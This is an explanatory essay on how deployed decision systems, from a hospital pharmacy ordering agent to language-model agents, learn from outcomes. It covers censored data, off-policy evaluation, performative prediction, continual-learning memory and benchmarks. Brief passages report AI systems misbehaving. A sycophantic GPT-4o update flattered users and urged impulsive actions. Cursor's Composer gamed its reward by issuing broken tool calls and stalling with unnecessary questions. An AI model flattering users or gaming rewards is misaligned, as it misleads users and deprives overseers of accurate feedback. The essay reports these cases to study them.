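Here dᵢ is the number of weeks in which demand was exactly a given amount, and nᵢ is the number of weeks with sales of at least that amount. Suppose the pharmacy stocks 100 packs for ten weeks. It sells 80 in five of them and runs out in the other five. It then stocks 150 for two weeks and sells 80 in one and 120 in the other. Demand was 80 in six of the twelve weeks, so the chance of a higher demand is 1 − 6/12 = 50%. Only one week had sales of 120 or more, and demand that week was exactly 120, so the estimator assigns the remaining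 50% to 120. The estimated average is 100, which is correct, while the average of the recorded sales is 91.7.

Without those two larger orders, the estimator could have shown that demand reached at least 100 in half of the weeks, but not whether it was 101 or 200. Modelling the censoring prevents the downward spiral but can't supply the missing evidence. To get it, the system has to explore, sometimes choosing an action for the information it will gain.

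A few exploratory orders can greatly improve later decisions. Kumar and Mouchtaki measured each method by its worst-case regret, the most it could add to costs, across possible patterns of demand, compared with ordering by someone who knew the pattern. The Kaplan–Meier method stopped improving after a few dozen censored records. But regret fell by about 23.5% when one of 50 records came from an order large enough to meet any possible demand, and by about 61% when five did. Under the sales-as-demand heuristic, these benefits faded quickly as further censored records diluted the informative ones. A system therefore needs to model the censoring to get the full benefit of exploration.

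*Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) studies a systematic way to explore. The system assigns a probability to each possible pattern of demand, draws a pattern at random according to those probabilities, and orders as if that pattern were true. While the system has little evidence, the draws differ widely and some lead to large orders. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike and the system explores less.

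The pharmacy may also be able to avoid the censoring. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) advises managers to try to measure or estimate lost sales. A shop may never know why a customer left, but a hospital can log each ward's request even when it has no packs to send. The log would still miss some demand if nurses stopped asking for a drug they knew had run out.

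### Reusing old decisions

Exploration is expensive, so developers try to learn from decisions that a system has already made. If the old system chose partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice, they can estimate how well a new policy would have done. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the standard formula for this, called inverse propensity weighting:

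estimated value = (1/N) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Each of the N past decisions has a situation x, an action a and a reward r. The formula multiplies each reward by the new policy's probability of taking that action and divides it by the old policy's probability. Actions that the old policy rarely took therefore count for more.

Suppose the pharmacy sent each of 1,000 orders to supplier A with 90% probability and to supplier B with 10%. About 100 orders went to B, and 80 of those arrived on time. To estimate the on-time rate if every order went to B, the pharmacy gives each order to A a weight of zero and each order to B a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is (80 × 10)/1,000, or 80%. Because the pharmacy chose suppliers at random, it didn't keep its easy orders for B, so the estimate is fair.

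The method is correct on average, but individual estimates can be far off. With these numbers, the typical error (the standard error) is about 9 percentage points. If the old system had chosen B only 1% of the time, each order to B would have a weight of 100 and the standard error would be about 28 points. If 12 orders then happened to go to B and 11 arrived on time, the formula would give an impossible 110%. In a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If a new policy makes a definite choice each day for 30 days, and the old system made the same choice with 50% probability each day, only about one in a billion of the old system's sequences would match, and each match would have a weight of about a billion.

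An action the old system never took has a probability of zero, so no weighting of the records can represent it. A script that always orders the same amount when stock reaches 40 packs leaves no evidence about any other amount. Loan records have the same gap if the lender always refuses certain applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, add that reweighting can't correct for reasons that were never recorded, such as a court judgment that led staff to overrule the credit score but isn't in the data.

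Developers can reduce the variance by training a model to predict the result of each action and using the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. This "doubly robust" estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. The thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes it as a default choice in many studies. But if the training data contains no repayment outcomes for refused applicants, the model has little basis for predicting theirs.

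Better data collection can help more than a better formula. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service that chooses among 10,000 items, and evaluated a new policy that recommends only the ten best. If the old system picks items uniformly at random, only one record in 1,000 concerns any of those ten. In the simulation, 1,000 records from a system that explored only among the ten items with the highest estimated appeal were as informative as 100,000 from the uniform system. However, the designers needed some idea of which items were good, and could have missed a good item by underestimating its appeal.

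Kozodoi and colleagues could test such methods unusually well because their lender had approved some loans at random. They found that guessing how refused applicants would have behaved improved the credit model only modestly. Correcting the estimate of the model's performance was more useful. They calculated that the lender's profit would rise by about 8% if it used the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept.

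### The limits of experimenting on patients

Approving risky loans at random costs a lender money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay, while withholding medicine at random could kill someone. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, requires doctors to protect the health of research participants as well as other patients.

Doctors run randomised trials under a condition called clinical equipoise, which Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, describes as genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Every patient must also receive competent care. Because the uncertainty must be among experts, an agent's own uncertainty is not enough to justify an experiment. If an agent has never seen what happens when a ward runs out of morphine, but every pharmacist knows, it is not justified in letting a ward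 run out to learn.

A trial can assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better so far, but this may slow learning. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, note that such designs help more participants but considerably reduce the trial's ability to detect a difference between the treatments. Few patients continue to receive the treatment that is behind, so the evidence about it stays weak.

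A pharmacy can learn about hidden demand by ordering more than usual, which mainly risks waste. It could also alternate between two suppliers that its staff consider equally reliable. It should not let stock run down to find out how low it can safely go.

Where exploration would be dangerous, researchers rely on old records, sometimes too heavily. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that trained treatment policies on past medical data. Only three had tested their policies in a prospective trial with people, and 45 relied entirely on historical records.

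They also showed how such records can mislead. Researchers often group medical data into fixed intervals of several hours. If a high glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fall in the same interval, the reading can look like a result of the change. In real intensive-care records, grouping reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of such pairs. Frost and colleagues then trained policies on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients. With data grouped into two- or four-hour intervals, evaluation on the same records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as those of the simulated clinician that had generated the data. In use, the policies only matched the clinician or did worse. Predictions made with the original timings were reasonably accurate, so the error came mainly from the grouping.

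### Too few outcomes, too late

Even a fair experiment may take too long. Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether a revised agent has reduced its rate of wrong orders from 5% to 4%. It sends half of its orders to each version. A common formula for the number of decisions each version needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.04, n is about 6,700. With 20 decisions a week split evenly between the two versions, the experiment takes about 13 years.

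If the pharmacy chose between the versions after 100 orders each, there would be roughly a 30% chance that the better version had made more mistakes. An agent that revises its methods after every bad month is therefore often responding to chance. Larger improvements are easier to detect, and a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 decisions per version, or less than two years. Fifty hospitals that pooled their results could detect the smaller improvement in about three months, if their suppliers and patients were similar enough. Rare errors need far more data, and detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% would take about 70,000 decisions per version.

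These times assume that each order's outcome is known immediately. Solozobov's *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that outcomes may arrive days or months after a decision, or never. If the pharmacy buys a year's supply of a drug that expires in eight months, it makes about 700 other decisions before it knows how many packs will go to waste. It also has to work out which of those decisions contributed to the result.

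Early results can also be unrepresentative. A week after a batch of orders is placed, the only completed deliveries are those that took a week or less. An agent that averages these leaves out the slower orders and so underestimates the delivery time. Hey reports that changing a clinical trial midway makes it more efficient only if early results come quickly and reliably predict the final ones.

An outcome that arrives late may still be a poor guide to whether the decision was good. Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, argue that when feedback is slow and has many possible causes, people should judge a decision by the assumptions and evidence behind it. If an order correctly allows for a 2% risk of a shortage, a shortage will still follow in two out of 100 such cases on average. But this advice doesn't explain how anyone would find out that the 2% estimate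 was wrong, which requires looking at outcomes.

### Changing conditions

Over 13 years, the hospital would open and close wards and its suppliers would change, so old records would become less relevant. But discarding them leaves fewer to learn from. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) studies systems that watch for a change in demand and then restart their estimates, and explains why censoring makes this harder. Suppose demand in busy weeks rises from 120 packs to 160. A pharmacy that stocks 100 sells 100 in those weeks both before and after the rise, so its sales records don't show the change.

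Sometimes the system's own decisions cause the change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They measure the error of a model θ on the data that result from using it:

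PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data distribution D stays the same whichever model people use. With a deployed decision system, D depends on the model's parameters θ, so data collected under an earlier model may be a poor test of the current one.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to a lender with invented numbers, shows how retraining behaves. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults at a rate of 0.6 + 0.2p when the lender predicts a rate of p. If the lender predicts 70% and sets its interest rates accordingly, 74% default. After it retrains, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 75%, where they match the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. They prove that retraining converges to a stable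 point if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Otherwise, it may never converge.

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. In this example, the prediction with the best Brier score is about 83%, which leads about 77% of borrowers to default. That prediction is further from the actual default rate than the stable prediction is, but it pushes the rate away from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A lender that cared only about its forecasting score would get a better one by causing more defaults.

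The shrinking pharmacy stock also ends at a stable point. The system forecasts sales of 80, stocks 80 and sells 80, so its forecasts are perfect. They would also be perfect if it forecast zero and left the shelf empty. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that calibrated predictions can always be found efficiently, even when they influence the outcomes, but warns that they aren't always desirable. Calibration therefore can't replace a measure of how well the decisions serve people.

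Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict a disease partly to prevent it. Similarly, if an agent predicts a shortage and orders enough extra packs to avoid it, the record shows a warning and no shortage. If the extra orders are left out of the training data, a model would learn that the warning signs are harmless. Suppliers may also adapt to how the agent chooses. If it always buys from whoever promises the fastest delivery, suppliers have a reason to promise dates they can't meet.

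### Measuring the wrong outcome

When the outcome that matters is slow or hard to measure, developers often use a proxy that is easier to measure and usually correlates with it. Jain and colleagues imagine a teacher who wants a physics student to understand the material but measures scores on routine exercises. The student scores 85% but can't explain why the forces in a collision are equal and opposite.

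In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

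OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, which score responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69, but at 40% the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that its combined changes had similarly weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that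 isolated the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI had tested the model before release. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

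Unlike the pharmacy, ChatGPT had little difficulty with scarce or delayed outcomes. It had about 500 million users a week, ratings arrived within moments, and the A/B test compared the new version with the old. More ratings of the same kind would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the answers.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B results were good. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but it takes longer to measure, and a user can stay satisfied for months with advice that turns out to be bad.

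## How do deployed systems learn, and do they improve?

Suppose the pharmacy has good evidence that one supplier promises delivery in six days but takes nine. Unless something in its ordering agent changes, the agent will rely on the six-day promise again next month.

### Four places to store a lesson

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, describes any such change with one equation:

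(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the system has learned and keeps outside the weights, and e is the new experience. The update U can change θ, s or both. The system can store a lesson in four places: the weights, the current context, a lasting memory, or the harness's instructions and tools.

The simplest place for an agent to keep a lesson is its context. Records of the late deliveries are still in the prompt when the agent plans its next order, so it can allow nine days for delivery. This works immediately and needs no training, but the lesson is lost when the conversation ends or the harness cuts it from the history. A long history is also expensive, since 1,000 delivery records of 200 tokens each would add 200,000 tokens to every call.

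With a lasting memory, the model writes a note to allow nine days for this supplier, and the harness retrieves it when the agent next considers buying there. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the use of memory into writing, organising, retrieving, and revising or forgetting, and each stage can fail. The model may record a delay as the supplier's fault when a storm caused it. The search may miss the note because the supplier has changed its name, or the note may stay in use after the supplier has become faster. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that a memory can fit the type of task and still rest on an outdated assumption. For example, a stored routine for finding the cheapest supplier still fits the task of ordering a drug, but it is the wrong one when a ward needs the drug tomorrow.

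A change to the harness doesn't depend on retrieval. Developers could change the tool that reads suppliers' quotes so that it adds the three days. The correction, including any mistake in it, then applies to every order at every hospital that uses the tool. If the supplier is slow in only one city, hospitals elsewhere will start ordering too early.

To store the lesson in the weights, developers turn the delivery records into training examples, adjust the weights, test the new model and deploy it. The lesson then takes up no space in the prompt, and it can include patterns that nobody has put into words. But staff can't read or delete it as they could a note, and the training may make the model worse at something it already did well.

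### Learning without changing the weights

*Agentic Context Engineering*, by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues (2025), presents ACE, a prominent example of learning through text alone. ACE keeps a "playbook" of short entries for the model to use in later tasks. The model attempts a task in one call, examines the result and draws lessons in a second, and turns those lessons into new or amended entries in a third. Ordinary code merges the entries into the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook.

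This precaution addresses a failure that the researchers call context collapse. In one test, a model that rewrote its entire memory cut it from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored with no memory.

ACE outperformed strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, it matched the top-ranked agent's average score while using a smaller, open model. ACE could learn without being given the correct answers, using signals such as whether its code ran. But it made results worse on one financial task where it had no reliable feedback.

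Microsoft has built a similar process into Foundry, its platform for developing agents. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of a shop's support agent. A customer wanted to cancel a $33 order after four hours, and the agent promised a full refund. Its instructions set a $5 fee for cancelling after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. No error appeared in the logs, but the agent's traces, the records of its requests, tool calls and answers, showed the same mistake several times that week.

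Foundry's Skill Optimization feature turns such traces into a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent opens when a task calls for it:

1. The software samples recent traces and labels each one acceptable or in need of improvement.
2. A model compares traces with opposite labels and writes lessons, each of which must quote a trace. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the trace.
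3. A planner looks for the smallest change to the agent's skills that would fix the pattern.
4. If the team has set up an evaluation, the software compares the changed agent with the current one on traces it didn't learn from.
5. The software checks the skill for quality and security and saves it as a new version.
6. A developer decides whether to attach it to the live agent, and can later go back to the old version.

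Komma and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2 points on Microsoft's internal benchmarks. The largest gain on unfamiliar questions was 19.9 points. These benchmarks resemble common business tasks, but they don't measure what happened to customers after a deployed agent adopted a skill.

Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* describes a related feature that proposes changes to an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. The feature first replays past failures with the unchanged agent and a simulated user, because some failures won't recur and a proposed fix shouldn't get credit for them. A developer again has to approve a change before it goes live, but the agent's tools really run during testing, before that approval. A pharmacy that didn't isolate its systems could therefore send real orders to suppliers. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop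 for Production Agents* (2026), the part that finds recurring problems is generally available, while the optimizer is still in preview.

This process can correct the refund mistake because the trace contains both the rule and the answer that broke it. But the trace of a drug order doesn't show whether the drug ran out three weeks later. Unless a hospital adds that information as feedback, the agent learns to follow its instructions more closely but doesn't learn from the results of its orders.

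### Learning in the weights

When developers train a model on new examples, it can lose abilities it had before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since 1989. It happens because the model uses the same weights for many purposes.

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days late a delivery will be. It predicts c for supplier A and c + b for supplier B. With c = 3 and b = −2, it correctly predicts three days for A and one for B. Supplier B's deliveries then start to arrive five days late, and developers retrain the model on those deliveries alone. The prediction for B has to rise by 4, and because c and b affect it equally, standard training raises each by 2, giving c = 5 and b = 0. The model is now right about B but predicts five days for A, whose deliveries are still three days late.

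One remedy, called replay, mixes old examples with the new ones. With A's records included, training leads to c = 3 and b = 2, which is right for both suppliers. Developers can also penalize changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or freeze the original model and train a small set of additional weights.

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Continually resetting a small share of the network's least-used units prevented most of the loss. These networks were small and started from random weights, so a large pretrained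 language model may not lose plasticity at the same rate.

Some companies do retrain models on live use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), describe how the code editor Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the user soon accepts or rejects each suggestion it shows. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

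0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is the same kind of threshold as the one for deciding whether to ask a pharmacist, but here training builds it into the model. The weights change by a rule called the policy gradient, which for a single suggestion is:

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a|x)

R is the reward, and the last term is the direction in weight space that makes action a more likely in situation x. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative reward moves them the opposite way, with α setting the step size. The rule requires actions from the model being trained, so each new version has to go to users before the next step. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data.

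The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer unwanted ones. So the model seems to have improved mainly by learning when not to make a suggestion.

In March 2026, Cursor said it retrains its coding agent Composer on live use about every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the model also learned to game the reward. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, it learned to issue broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Such questions could be mistaken for a sign that the agent recognizes its own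 uncertainty.

GitHub met a milder version of this problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. *The road to better completions* explains that training for the highest acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text users keep. It releases models more cautiously than Cursor does. It tests each candidate offline, has its own staff use it and runs an A/B experiment.

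Few decision systems get feedback this quickly. At 20 orders a week, the pharmacy would take more than 380,000 years to make as many decisions as Tab makes in a day.

### Does memory help? Continual Learning Bench

A high score after a month of use doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because it may have been just as good on the first day. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice on the same problems. In one run it keeps what it has gathered from earlier problems, and in the other it starts afresh each time. The gain on problem t is the difference in reward:

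gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(without)

To compare tasks, they divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (average with − average without) / (maximum − average without)

For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, averaged 0.205 out of 1 on questions about a database without experience and 0.551 with it. Its normalised gain was 0.346/0.795, or about 44%.

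The benchmark has 301 problems across six tasks. The problems in each task share a hidden pattern that a system can discover only as it works. Domain experts checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable.

| Task | Problems | What the system can learn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including those now silent | Match with the true channels |
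| Software repair | 19 | The layout and habits of two projects | Working fixes in few steps |
| Disease studies | 20 | Causes of survival shared by five studies | Accuracy beyond a simple average |
| Database questions | 40 | Table names and data formats | Right answers with few queries |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent | Chips won |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Accuracy of forecasts |

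Conditions also change during a task. Halfway through the database task, for instance, some tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

Asawa and colleagues compared several kinds of memory. Plain context keeps the whole conversation in the prompt for as long as it fits. With Notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps its playbook. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex shorten the conversation as it grows. In the table, reward measures performance relative to GPT-5.4 without experience, so a negative figure means a system did worse than that baseline.

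| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
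| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.2 |

All twelve systems gained something on average, but even the best captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is clearest for ACE, which cost over three times as much as plain context with the same model and gained less than half as much. It is less clear for the others, because Mem0 tied with plain context on gain with GPT-5.4 but had a lower reward, and Notepad did slightly better than plain context on both measures with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error. The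 figures on Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, are slightly different and put Mem0 ahead with GPT-5.4, with a gain of 22.4% compared with 18.9% for plain context.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. ACE gained almost nothing on radio monitoring but earned the highest reward of any system on software repair. No system made much progress on the disease studies, where the agent never received its score. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard betting unit) over 120 hands without experience, but only 115 when it kept a notepad, possibly because notes about one opponent misled it against the next.

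With plain context, a model still has the full record when it sees a new problem and can decide then which details matter, whereas a summary may have left some of them out. This advantage should shrink as the record grows. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) accepts that the sequences may have been too short to expose the limits of plain context.

Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into two parts. "Stability" is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the system can use only its older experience, and "plasticity" is the gain on the problems that follow. Their measure of stability differs from the usual one, which tests whether a system can still do its old tasks after learning new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Notepad was the most stable system, while plain context and Claude Code gained mostly through plasticity.

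In the furniture task, one agent showed a failure of stability by overreacting to its scores. After a score of 0.945, it concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York and lowered its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. The next score was 0.936, so it concluded that the new forecast was too low and predicted a rise from 321 to 580. Each score was a single number for 75 predictions, so it couldn't show whether the bed frame forecast was the problem. The agent still revised that forecast both times, and made the second correction without taking the first into account.

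In the disease task, an agent with a notepad had seen several earlier studies relevant to the current one but didn't recognise that they applied. It dismissed the 28 patient groups it couldn't observe directly as belonging to a different study, and submitted the same survival estimates for all of them.

### Related tasks and newer models

Whether memory seems useful depends on whether later tasks have anything in common with earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing two kinds of task sequence across coding, research and language understanding. Controlled sequences are designed so that later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while naive sequences don't guarantee any overlap.

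The evaluation covers three properties of an agent's memory: plasticity, or how much new experience improves later work; stability, or whether the memory stays useful without interfering; and generalisation, or whether it helps on tasks outside the sequence. Differences in plasticity between memory designs were clear on the controlled task sequences but barely visible on the naive ones. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse. A pharmacy could therefore see a large benefit from memory if it tested an agent on repeat orders from the same suppliers, and none if every order involved a new drug and a new supplier.

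Results on newer models are harder to interpret. Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026. *Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models with frozen weights, in harnesses that could keep what the system learned. Each of its 120 professional tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% of the levels. These figures include second attempts after feedback, which raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

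These scores don't isolate learning as the gain measure does. Opus 5's results are close to those of an agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached, which would pass about 46% of all levels and complete about 24% of the tasks. If the levels were equally hard, this would suggest that Opus 5 didn't improve from one level to the next. If the levels became harder, it may have learned enough to offset the added difficulty.

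*SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models in three harnesses and found that models differ widely in how well they use the same harness and memory. *ContinualSkillBench* reports that working through related tasks in order usually helps, but that the gains vary greatly between models and subjects. A hospital that switches models may therefore need to retest a memory system that helped the previous one.

### Can a system with frozen weights learn?

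An agent whose memory grows while its weights stay the same arguably still learns if its experience improves its behaviour and the improvement lasts, though some researchers doubt this. An early example is *CLIN* (Majumder and colleagues, 2023), an agent that uses a frozen model and stores lessons from simulated science experiments as text. On repeated attempts at the same task, it outperformed Reflexion, an earlier agent that also stored lessons as text, by 23 points. Memory from earlier work also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks. Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, likewise argues that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for example by learning to choose the right tool.

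On this view, the learner is the whole system, and the frozen model is only one of its parts. A computer can likewise run a program that learns without its processor changing. The parts outside the weights can include more than text. In the furniture task, agents could save code and trained statistical models for later years, so a frozen language model could build and improve its own forecasting model.

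The opposing argument is that a system can store information without absorbing it. A frozen model handles its thousandth order like a temporary pharmacist on a first day with excellent notes. The notes may prevent many mistakes, but the pharmacist still has to find, understand and apply the right one each time. According to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a system that has internalised new information should update outdated beliefs, combine new facts with what it already knew, use a fact when it is only indirectly relevant, and recognise gaps in its knowledge. The agent that dismissed 28 patient groups failed to use indirectly relevant evidence that was in its notes.

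In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems that learn mainly from human data will struggle to go beyond what humans already know. They say future agents should instead learn from a continuous stream of their own actions and the results, with rewards that come from the world rather than from a person's judgement of each action beforehand. A health agent, for instance, might follow someone's sleep and activity for months and adapt its advice to what worked. They criticise existing assistants for mostly handling short exchanges and carrying little or nothing from one to the next.

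That last criticism doesn't apply to a system with lasting memory, so their case doesn't rule out frozen weights. But they expect reinforcement learning to let agents discover strategies that no human has described, and a frozen model can only interpret its notes with the abilities from its original training. Asawa also favours changing the weights, and suggests, as a research hypothesis, that developers should design models to learn continually from the start instead of adding memory to a finished one. Continual Learning Bench can't yet test this hypothesis, because none of the twelve systems updated its weights.

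If learning means that past outcomes improve later decisions, a system with frozen weights can learn, and the gain measure can be used to quantify the improvement. The stronger claim that it can keep learning indefinitely has much less support. For a hospital, the choice between training the model and having it write notes also depends on how much evidence the hospital has. Cursor reports that training on live use is noisy and needs large batches of data to make progress, whereas an agent can write a note after one late delivery. The note may be wrong, but a pharmacist can read and delete it.

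## Must a system meet all three criteria to count as agentic?

Suppose a hospital's ordering agent plans months ahead but overstates its confidence and forgets each task once it finishes. Most people would call it an agent, although it meets only one of the three criteria. Whether they would be right depends on whether the criteria are conditions every agent must meet, a measure of how agentic a system is, or a description of an agent people can reasonably trust.

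### Conditions for being an agent

Of the three criteria, learning has the strongest case for being required. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. They give the example of a clock whose maker somehow knows that the owner will fly to Australia on a certain date, and builds in a mechanism to adjust the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its maker.

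Reacting to events isn't enough for this kind of autonomy. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of such interruptions. She responds to the caterpillar's new position but never learns that her plan is failing. An ordering agent without lasting memory can behave similarly. Each month it relies on a supplier's promise of six-day delivery, finds that the packs are late and makes an emergency purchase.

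This view of autonomy has been influential. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 papers and found that many relied on it. By its count, 13 of the papers treat learning as an attribute of agentic AI, but none of the eight attributes it lists concerns how well a system judges its own knowledge. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), by a NATO research group, went further. It requires, among other things, that an agent can learn new knowledge and revise its model of the world.

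Russell and Norvig's argument doesn't support such a strict requirement, because they describe a lack of autonomy, not of agency. Their 2020 edition, as quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), keeps their broad definition of an agent, which doesn't require learning. They want agents to learn mainly because designers' knowledge is usually incomplete or wrong. If designers knew everything about the environment, the agent could act correctly without learning, though it would be fragile. How much a pharmacy system needs to learn therefore depends on how often its suppliers and wards change.

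The contrast between a designer's knowledge and an agent's own experience is also hard to apply to language models. Nobody wrote a rule telling the ordering agent what to do when a supplier replaces ampoules with syringes. Its weights come from text that many people wrote and from trial and error during training. If that trial and error counts as the agent's own experience, a frozen agent acquired some autonomy before deployment.

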